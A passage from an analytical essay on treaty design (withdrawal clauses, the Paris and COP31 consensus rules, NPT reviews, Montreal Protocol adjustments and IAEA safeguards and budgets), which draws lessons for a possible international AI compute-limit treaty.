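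A withdrawal clause can improve these odds if it delays exit for longer than a government's wish to leave lasts. Under a Paris-style clause, no member could leave before the end of the fourth year, which leaves six years of exposure. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of keeping all three then rises from 21 to about 40 per cent. This assumes that a government that wanted to leave in year two has changed its mind or lost office by year four. If it hasn't, the clause only postpones the exit. The US exit from the Paris Agreement took effect in 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. If the delay had been three months longer, Biden could have revoked the notice in time.

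### Whether the terms do any work

All this assumes that a treaty's terms affect what states do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave a serious reason to doubt this in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states keep most of their treaties because they sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deep treaty gives its members more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger punishment, which few treaties provide. By this reasoning, companies would fully comply with a compute limit set above what they planned to use for any training run, but the limit would protect nobody.

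Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) showed that a statistical study can overstate a treaty's effect if the states that join would have complied anyway. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can formally promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade. Beth Simmons had found that states that made the promise restricted payments less, and took this as evidence that the promise bound them. Von Stein pointed out that IMF staff encouraged states to sign only after they had removed their restrictions. Once she accounted for this, most of the apparent effect disappeared, which meant that the promise had mainly identified states that were already going to avoid restrictions.

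States also choose exit terms to suit the problem, so the effects of those terms are just as hard to evaluate. If states put generous withdrawal clauses in their riskiest agreements, those agreements may fail as often as others even though the clauses help. That could be why Debre and Dijkstra found no link between such clauses and whether organisations survive.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They matched each state that signed the IMF promise with a similar one that had not, and still found a difference in behaviour afterwards. Matching only works for differences that researchers can observe, so a government's private intentions could still explain the result. Koremenos argues that states would not bargain so hard over notice periods and end dates if these didn't matter. The bargaining shows that negotiators believe the terms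 matter, but they might be wrong. Even screening has some value. If only states that mean to comply will accept intrusive inspections, other states can learn from who signs which ones mean to comply.

Koremenos has also disputed how to measure commitment. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), by Julian Nyarko, compared American treaties approved by the Senate with executive agreements, which presidents conclude by other routes. Nyarko found that the Senate-approved treaties stayed longer on the official list of treaties in force, and inferred that they represent a more serious commitment.

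Koremenos objected that many executive agreements were never meant to last. The United States signed four food-aid agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, each with its own list of goods. Nyarko's method would treat the end of each as a failure, although cooperation continued throughout. Among the 76 agreements in Koremenos's sample that involved the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain conditions and to have an end date. She added that a treaty can last forever because it requires almost nothing. In her view, the coffee agreements changed American policy more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination has.

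Her criticism of lifespan as a measure is convincing, but her evidence for end dates is weaker than she suggests. It shows that states choose end dates when the future is uncertain, not that they comply better with agreements that have them. She recommends looking at how long cooperation lasts across a series of agreements, which distinguishes cases that Nyarko's method would treat alike. The 1962 coffee agreement and New START both ended roughly as their drafters had planned, but the coffee agreement had successors for decades, while New START was the last in a line of nuclear agreements that began in 1972.

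## Review cycles and voting rules in the climate and nuclear treaties

States can revise a treaty's terms while it stays in force, instead of negotiating a new agreement every few years as the coffee exporters did to revise their quotas. This avoids the risk that the old agreement expires before the next one is ready. Under the Paris Agreement, each government revises its own pledge every five years. The parties to the UN climate convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty make joint decisions at conferences, where a single objection can block a decision. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the rules for all parties.

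### One round of Paris pledges

The Paris Agreement sets no emissions limits for individual countries. Each government writes its own pledge and must submit a new one every five years, which should go further than the last. Two years before new pledges are due, the parties complete a global stocktake, a joint review of how far they are from the agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to stop it at 1.5°C.

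Nobody can enforce the Paris Agreement's rule that each new pledge must go further than the last. The agreement's compliance committee can take up the case of a country that submits nothing, but it may not judge a pledge's content. In 2020 Brazil kept the percentage cut it had promised for 2030 but applied it to a higher estimate of its past emissions, which would have let it emit more than its earlier pledge allowed. Brazil reversed the change three years later.

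The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023. Its decision called on countries to contribute to transitioning away from fossil fuels in their energy systems, as Goodfellow (2026) recalls in *The COP We Need #7*. Governments then had until 10 February 2025 to submit pledges for 2035 that took the stocktake into account, but only 13 parties met the deadline. By 18 November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, 167 parties had submitted new pledges, according to the UNFCCC's draft *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The next stocktake is due in 2028, as Brown, Cassel and colleagues (2026) note in *The Road to Antalya*.

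The new climate pledges are weak as well as late. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates that, if fully carried out, they would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. The lowest path back to 1.5°C that it still considers possible requires a 45 per cent cut, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The UN climate secretariat expects a smaller cut of 6 per cent by 2035, when 1.5°C would require about 60 per cent from 2019 levels, as Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reported in October 2026.

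UNEP's projections of warming by 2100 have nevertheless fallen considerably since 2015. The middle two rows below come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and the latest figure for pledges is from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

| UNEP report | Warming under current policies | Warming if states keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | almost 4°C | 3–3.5°C |
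| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

UNEP also reports an emissions gap, the difference between what the world would emit if states kept their pledges and what a temperature goal allows. In 2015, it estimated that the gap to a 2°C path would be about 12 billion tonnes in 2030. In 2025, its estimate for 2035 was again 12 billion tonnes, and the gap to 1.5°C was 23 billion, according to Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into 'Catastrophic Warming'* (2025).

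A year later the two figures were 6 and 16 billion tonnes. All of the apparent progress toward 1.5°C came from a change in the emissions path used for comparison. The old path assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020. UNEP replaced it with one that starts in 2025 and lets warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before it falls again. Under the old path, the 1.5°C gap would be 25 billion tonnes, according to UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP had a good reason for the change, since cuts can no longer begin in 2020. But reviewers who restart the path from the parties' current position can make a missed target look closer than it is.

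### How much the agreement can claim

Carbon Brief reports that emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. UNEP thinks the Paris Agreement played a key role in lowering temperature projections, according to *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025).

Cheap clean energy is the main rival explanation. Solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than the most optimistic forecasts predicted. But the price of solar panels had already fallen by about four-fifths between 2009 and 2015, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. The two explanations are hard to separate, because cheap panels make governments more willing to promise emissions cuts, and the policies that follow create demand for more panels.

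The timing of changes in warming projections offers limited evidence of whether the five-year cycle drives progress. If it does, each round of pledges should lower the projections. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a research group that assesses national policies, finds that progress has stalled for five years. It projects 2.7°C under current policies, slightly more than in 2021, and concludes that the 2035 pledges did not meaningfully improve the outlook. UNEP reached a similar conclusion. Its projection for pledges fell by 0.3°C between the 2024 and 2025 reports, but a change of method accounted for 0.1°C of that fall, and the upcoming American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C.

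Only one of Climate Action Tracker's warming projections improved over the past year, from 2.2 to 2.1°C, and it also includes governments' binding long-term targets. This again suggests that governments find distant promises easier to make.

The Paris Agreement probably contributed to the earlier fall in projected warming. Many governments wrote their first national climate plan because the Paris summit required one. There is much less evidence that the rule that each pledge should go further than the last has helped. The agreement's five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, a compute limit would loosen 243-fold within one cycle.

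### Why the climate conference never votes

Every substantive decision of the UN climate conference, including the stocktake, needs consensus. Grist points out that this is unusual, because most UN bodies can vote in at least some circumstances. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) traces the rule to a dispute in the early 1990s. The secretariat had drafted standard rules of procedure for the first conference, in Berlin in 1995. Draft rule 42 allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort.

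Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters objected because they wanted to be able to block a stronger treaty with binding emissions targets, which small island states and Germany had already proposed. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel companies advised the exporters and openly passed them notes during meetings, until the chairman barred anyone without a government badge from the floor.

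The United States, France and other rich donors also insisted on consensus for financial decisions, because the countries that receive climate money greatly outnumber the donors and could outvote them. The oil exporters then proposed a three-quarters vote on everything, including money, which they knew the donors would refuse. The convention requires parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so opponents of majority voting could block any rule that allowed it. Since then the parties have applied all the draft rules except rule 42, which covers voting.

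In principle, a three-quarters majority could amend the convention to add a voting rule, as Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed in 2011. But each government would have to ratify the change, so some parties might accept votes while others did not. The proposal never gained enough support.

The parties to the UN climate convention have never defined consensus. Six countries prevented the conference from adopting the Copenhagen Accord in 2009. A year later the Mexican chair overruled Bolivia, and in 2012 the Qatari chair ignored Russia's request to speak and declared the decision adopted. A government therefore can't be sure that its objection will block a decision. Depledge acknowledges that the parties still adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, but she thinks a few objectors have weakened or delayed many other decisions.

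### The collapse in Antalya

The thirty-first climate conference (COP31) met in Antalya in November 2026, with Türkiye as host and Australia leading the negotiations. According to *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026), the first draft of the main political decision proposed consultations on how the parties make decisions, with a dialogue in June 2027. Russia and the Arab Group rejected that draft. Tuvalu wanted a working group on voting, while the Papua New Guinea–Mexico proposal stayed on hold.

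The hardest dispute was over whether to repeat the Dubai wording on fossil fuels. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister in charge of the talks, later said that the European Union and others insisted on the wording, while Saudi Arabia wanted it left out. The final text omitted it, though it recalled the Dubai agreement as a whole and set a target for carbon capture. Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP We Need #6* that the EU, Britain, Norway, Panama and three other small states refused to accept the text. The "Antalya pact" therefore failed on 22 November, two days after the conference should have ended.

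Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for a network that campaigns for developing countries, blame the EU for the pact's failure in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses. Goodfellow, who supports majority voting, asks why the drafters built their compromise around what an oil exporter could accept. The two accounts are compatible. The text needed the consent of the oil exporters, the EU and the islands, so the exporters could keep words out of it and the EU and the islands could reject what was left.

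A vote probably would not have produced the stronger text. The EU claimed the support of 130 countries, according to Chatterjee and Kung, just short of two-thirds of the convention's 198 parties. They also count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not support the EU's request. A two-thirds vote might instead have passed the weaker pact over the objections of the most ambitious governments.

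Climate Home News' *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* proposes deciding by a seven-eighths majority, or by separate majorities of developed and developing countries. It argues that such rules would almost certainly have allowed stronger language at recent conferences. But 25 countries could still block a decision under a seven-eighths rule, and far more than that seem to have been opposed in Antalya.

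Panama had written before the final session that it would object to any decision that did not open a path to simple-majority votes. It did object, but won no reform. The parties failed to agree on the separate agenda item about decision-making, so a procedural rule automatically moved it to next year's agenda. They also failed to agree on guidance about what future pledges should contain, and that item moved to next year too, which makes the next round of pledges less likely to be easy to compare.

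The collapse of the COP31 talks did not cancel existing pledges. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the conference adopted many other items, though most were limited or procedural, and that around 80 countries signed a voluntary electrification target. On 3 December, Simon Stiell, head of the UN climate secretariat, promised more continuity between conferences and stronger advice to their hosts. The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) notes that these reforms leave the consensus rule in place.

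### Nuclear reviews without an outcome

The NPT's members also try to reach consensus when they review the treaty, normally every five years. They last succeeded in 2010. In 2015 the United States rejected a plan for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia rejected references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

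The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to save the 2026 text by removing what states disputed, and cut it from 13 pages to 8. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises also jointly removed specific commitments on disarmament. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) observes that by the last day even many of the treaty's traditional supporters were indifferent to the draft. Viet never put the draft to the members for a decision. When he asked them to agree at least on improvements to the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

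These failures did not change the NPT's legal duties, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out after the 2026 conference (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The treaty has been permanent since 1995, so it needs no renewal, and the IAEA, whose board can decide by majority, runs the inspections.

Successful review conferences also achieved less than their supporters hoped. In 2000 the members agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament, including bringing the nuclear test ban into force and preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Neither happened, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty less than three years after the conference. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 had no agreed outcome, but the treaty stayed in force.

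Elbahtimy considers this reasoning "self-soothing". A treaty also depends on its members' willingness to invest in it, which he thinks repeated failure wears down. The damage is clearest in disarmament, where the treaty obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate but sets no dates or numbers, so other members depend on the reviews to obtain anything specific. Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that, with New START gone, none of the nuclear powers are negotiating new limits on their arsenals. Chatham House predicts that many states will conclude that the nuclear powers care only about stopping others from getting the bomb. That conclusion could eventually weaken those states' own restraint.

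The NPT can survive failed reviews partly because its central rule doesn't go out of date. A state that promised in 1970 not to build a nuclear weapon would break the same promise by building one today. A compute limit, by contrast, would be almost useless if it went unrevised through two or three failed reviews.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its own rules

The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original text, reproduced in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The current text requires rich countries to have stopped using them by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, except for some essential uses.

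The parties made this change through a procedure they call adjustment, which the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
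4. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice of it. It binds every party, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol apply only to chemicals already on its lists. To add a chemical, the parties must amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end rich countries' use of CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

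The parties have never had to take the vote, but the possibility of one probably still helps, because a government that expects to be outvoted has more reason to compromise than one that can block a decision.

The table compares two adjustments with two amendments. The adjustment dates come from the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The last column applies the same delay to a compute limit, again assuming a threefold improvement each year.

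| Change | Adopted | In force | How far a compute limit would loosen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustments | June 1990 | March 1991 | about 2 times |
| Copenhagen adjustments | November 1992 | September 1993 | about 2.5 times |
| Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol | October 2016 | January 2019 | about 11 times |
| Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol | December 2012 | December 2020 | about 7,000 times |

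The Doha Amendment set emissions targets for 2013 to 2020 and took effect on the last day of that period. Even an adjustment would be slow compared with AI development. The London changes took about fourteen months, including the six months' notice before the meeting.

The ozone layer is healing. A 2018 UN handbook put its expected recovery around mid-century, and a UN-backed assessment in 2022 put it at about 2040 for most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol has also survived at least one serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The protocol's voting rule had little to do with this, because the scientists found the breach through a network of air-monitoring stations.

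### Whether the ozone problem was just easy

Regulation, or the expectation of it, helped to create the CFC substitutes that later made stricter regulation cheap. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, stopped its research into substitutes around 1980 because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs stayed legal. It resumed the research in 1986, when regulation looked likely, and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Sceptics often argue that CFCs were an easy case because few companies made them and cheap substitutes were available. They are right that the industry was small, but the substitutes were not ready in 1987.

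It also gave some companies a reason to support strict rules, because a producer that has invested in a substitute gains when the old product disappears. This may be why majorities kept tightening the ozone rules, while EU majorities have both tightened and loosened the carbon market.

Methyl bromide is a harder test. Farmers use this gas to kill soil pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. It had many thousands of users, some of whom had no good alternative. The parties used adjustments in 1995 and 1997 to bring rich countries' phase-out forward to 2005. The United States then obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 use, and it received smaller ones for over a decade afterwards. The procedure was the same as for CFCs, but the result was slower and weaker, which supports the sceptics.

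Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals, do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the parties agreed to reduce them. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The protocol's fund for developing countries has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of plans in 91 countries. Progress on substitutes has been uneven, so the HFC result suggests that the protocol can work even when conditions are less favorable. The result is not evidence for majority voting, though, because each state chose whether to ratify the amendment.

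The sceptics are partly right. Adjustments work quickly when companies have something else to sell, and the prospect of tighter rules can push companies to develop it. Advanced AI resembles CFCs in that a handful of companies train the most capable models and even fewer make the best chips. But a company barred from training a stronger model has no equally capable substitute to sell. In that respect, a compute limit looks more like the limits on methyl bromide, and members would probably face constant requests for exemptions.

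### What powerful states will accept

A state that joins a treaty that a majority can revise accepts rules it has not seen yet. The most powerful states have the most reason to refuse such terms, because they can often get what they want without the treaty. The NPT's drafters gave the five recognised nuclear powers a veto over amendments. An amendment also needs the approval of other states, and it binds only the states that ratify it. The members have never amended the treaty.

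As a compromise, the original Montreal Protocol required the two-thirds majority for an adjustment to also represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Large consumers such as the United States and the European Community could therefore block a change together, though smaller countries could not. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and other countries, according to the text of the London Amendment on the Ozone Secretariat's website. By then the largest consumers had already joined, including the United States, whose Senate had approved the protocol by 83 votes to 0.

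Staying outside was also expensive, because members banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. A member that lost a vote could leave only after four years of obligations and a year's notice, and would then face the same trade ban. Every member of the United Nations is now a party, so majority revision has not permanently kept any of them out of the treaty.

American law may limit how far this model can be applied. In 2006 a US appeals court refused to enforce one of the parties' decisions on methyl bromide exemptions as domestic law. The court saw a constitutional problem in letting an international body make binding American law after the Senate had approved the treaty. Adjustments would probably fare better in court, because the text the Senate approved calls them binding. An AI treaty would need equally explicit wording, and senators might well resist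 it.

Copying the Montreal Protocol's 1987 consumption test for AI would mean weighting votes by compute. The United States probably has more than half of the world's AI compute, so it could block any change alone, which might lead China to refuse to join. If every state had an equal vote, countries without an AI industry could set the limit for the United States and China. Neither is likely to accept that unless staying out would seriously disadvantage it, for instance because members refuse to sell it chips or chipmaking equipment.

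Under the original Montreal Protocol, a 50 per cent cut in CFCs would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. States could likewise write a falling compute limit into an AI treaty and require a large majority to halt it. The United States and China would then know before they signed how strict the limit could become without a further vote. But the schedule would rest on a guess about how fast training methods will improve, and if they improved faster than expected, the members would have to vote to tighten the limit.

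## How staff, inspections and budgets kept the IAEA going

Members that can vote to tighten a limit still have to check whether everyone is keeping it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material. Its inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks a year in some 180 countries, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). The agency has existed since 1957, but in June 2026 it had enough money for about two more months, and its inspectors had not seen the most dangerous material in Iran for a year.

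### How the agency works

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953. Countries would get help with civil nuclear technology if they accepted checks that they were not using it for weapons. The founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in 1957, and the agency still does both jobs. It inspects uranium enrichment plants and also helps hospitals treat cancer. That help gives countries with little interest in inspections a reason to support the agency.

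All of the IAEA's roughly 180 member states belong to the General Conference, which meets every September and approves the budget. A 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. Under an article of the Statute cited in the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026), some Board seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so the United States, Russia and China are always members. The General Conference elects the other members for two years at a time. Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority decides most questions, including whether a state has broken its obligations. The Director General, since 2019 the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, runs the staff, who may not take instructions from any government.

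Before the agency can inspect a state, the state must sign a safeguards agreement with it, which is a separate step from joining. Each state has its own agreement, so if Iran breaks its agreement, Japan's stays in force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign an agreement that covers all its nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises don't have to sign one, though they have all let the agency inspect some civil sites.

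Under a safeguards agreement, the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the records at each plant, count and weigh the material, and take samples. They also maintain what the agency calls "continuity of knowledge" by leaving seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

How often inspectors should check nuclear material depends on how quickly a state could turn it into a bomb. The interval is a month for highly enriched uranium and a year for the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel. The agency measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

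When the figures don't match, the agency asks the state to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Director General reports to the Board, which can vote to find the state non-compliant and report it to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off technical help or recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership privileges, but only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country.

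### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and by the 1980s inspectors were visiting its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They never reported anything missing. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave the agency the right to search anywhere in the country. Within months inspectors uncovered a secret enrichment programme that employed thousands of people. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that earlier inspectors had no right to enter. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over a team that was photographing trucks carrying equipment away.

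The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete, so a state could pass every inspection while cheating with material it had never declared.

In 1992 the Board confirmed that existing agreements allowed the agency to demand a special inspection at an undeclared site. In 1993 the staff began a reform programme, called "93+2" because it was supposed to take two years. In 1995 the Board approved the parts that needed no new legal authority, such as wiping surfaces inside declared plants to test for traces of enriched uranium. The rest needed new commitments from states, and in May 1997 the Board approved a model text for them, the Additional Protocol.

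A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to factories that make centrifuge parts, as well as some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at a site and want to see another building there.

The model Additional Protocol took six years to produce after the discoveries in Iraq, and states took even longer to accept it. The number of states with a protocol in force passed 100 in about 2010 and 140 in the mid-2020s. The Board could approve the model on its own, but each state chooses whether to sign, so those with something to hide can decline. Brazil and Egypt refused for decades without penalty. Iran applied the protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, but never ratified it.

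This reform is still one of the best examples of an international inspectorate correcting its own failures. The agency had permanent staff who understood how Iraq had deceived them and could draft a remedy while governments were busy elsewhere. A yearly conference would have struggled to do the same. But the reform also depended on a war that gave inspectors access no safeguards agreement would have allowed. Without that access, they might not have learned what they were missing.

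### How a finding reached the Security Council

Inspectors used the new techniques in Iran. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors first visited the site in February 2003. They also wanted to take samples at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. Iran refused until August 2003 and renovated the building in the meantime. The samples still contained particles of highly enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with nuclear material it had not declared.

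The Director General reported a long series of breaches by Iran in November 2003, but the Board held off on a formal finding of non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment. After Iran restarted part of the programme in 2005, the Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, and this time Russia and China voted in favour.

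The Council first ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. When Iran did not, the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006 and added to them in the following years, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The first sanctions came 40 months after the samples from Kalaye. In this case every part of the system worked as its designers had intended, but Iran kept adding centrifuges until the negotiations that led to the 2015 deal.

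### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left the country.

By November 2025, inspectors had returned to Iran and inspected many of the undamaged sites, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). They could not visit the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and all field work in Iran stopped. The next inspection took place around the start of June, at the Bushehr power plant, according to Grossi's June statement (IAEA, 2026). Later that month, the Board found Iran in non-compliance over inspectors' lack of access.

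On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. It was the Board's first referral of Iran in twenty years.

The main concern is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which inspectors last verified shortly before the bombing in June 2025. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This fits Grossi's warning, repeated in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from the stock if it decided to. By November 2026 inspectors had gone 17 months without checking material that they should check every month. The agency also "does not know" exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it holds any nuclear material. Inspectors were due to see the plant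 for the first time on the day the strikes began.

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". Iran also refuses to discuss inspections while the American president is threatening to attack again. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that no technical reason prevents access and that inspectors have long been ready (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

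Some of the damaged buildings may well be unsafe, but Iran has also failed to send updated reports on its nuclear material, which it could write without letting inspectors in. Its complaint about military threats is harder to dismiss, because two countries bombed sites that were under safeguards, and one of those countries sits on the Board and co-sponsored the resolution against Iran. Other governments may now wonder whether the information they give inspectors could help an enemy choose targets, and that worry could weaken safeguards well beyond Iran.

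The Security Council has done very little with the referral. Russia and China had joined Iran in a statement that the Board's decision "lacks a legal basis". They also blocked the committee that oversees UN sanctions on Iran, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). They vetoed a panel of experts that would have supported the sanctions, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). When the Council met on 27 October to discuss the referral, Grossi urged Iran to grant access "without any further delay". Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that many saw the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions.

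### What the agency kept and what it lost

The agency's standards survived both wars. Nobody on the Board has proposed that Iran should account for its uranium less strictly because inspectors can't reach it. The agency also kept its data. Because inspectors had been measuring the stock regularly, governments know that 440.9 kg of uranium is now unverified, and inspectors will have a baseline for comparison if they return. The Board could also make a formal finding against the wishes of two nuclear powers, whereas a single objection had blocked a decision at the NPT's review conference a few months earlier.

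The IAEA needed Iran's cooperation for access and the Security Council for enforcement. It lost access in June 2025 and could not obtain enforcement in 2026. Grossi told the Board in June that the agency could not currently carry out its duties under Iran's safeguards agreement, except at Bushehr.

A finding can remain useful for years after the Security Council fails to act on it. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria, which the agency later concluded was very probably a secret reactor. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, over Russian and Chinese opposition, but the Council took no action. The agency kept the case open for thirteen more years, until rebels overthrew the government and the new authorities let inspectors visit the sites they had asked to see. In September 2026 Grossi cited the agency's work on verifying Syria's compliance as a success, according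 to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026).

Waiting did less harm in Syria than in North Korea because the Syrian reactor was already in ruins. North Korea last expelled the IAEA's inspectors in April 2009 and has tested five nuclear weapons since, the first a month later. The agency's staff in Vienna still study satellite images of North Korea's nuclear sites and publish a report on the sites every year.

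A long gap in inspectors' access would probably be worse for AI than for uranium. If Iran still has its 440.9 kg of uranium, inspectors can weigh it when they return. But a developer can copy a trained model in hours, and inspectors who came back after 17 months might have no way to find out how many copies existed or who had them.

### Paying for inspections

IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) lists a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, which members fund through assessed contributions. Verification receives €171.4 million, or 39 per cent of the operating part. The agency's full plans for the year come to €759 million, about a quarter of which had no funding when members approved the budget.

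From the 1980s a group of mostly Western governments, which paid most of the bills, insisted on "zero real growth" across the UN system, meaning that budgets could rise only in line with prices. They later pressed for "zero nominal growth", which keeps budgets flat even when prices rise. The agency's staff proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, but members agreed on zero nominal growth. The agency puts the difference at €51 million over the two years. If prices rise by 3.8 per cent a year, as it assumed, the same budget will buy about 7 per cent less in 2027 than in 2025. Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is at a record high and still growing.

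Voluntary contributions fill part of the gap. They made up 34.7 per cent of the agency's revenue in 2025, according to the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries. Governments that refuse to raise the regular budget sometimes pay voluntarily for programmes they care about. This has kept useful work going, but it lets rich donors choose which work gets funded. The money can also disappear quickly, and it fell by 5.1 per cent in 2025. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), the European Union complains that the agency's nuclear security work, which includes protecting material from theft, relies too heavily on voluntary contributions.

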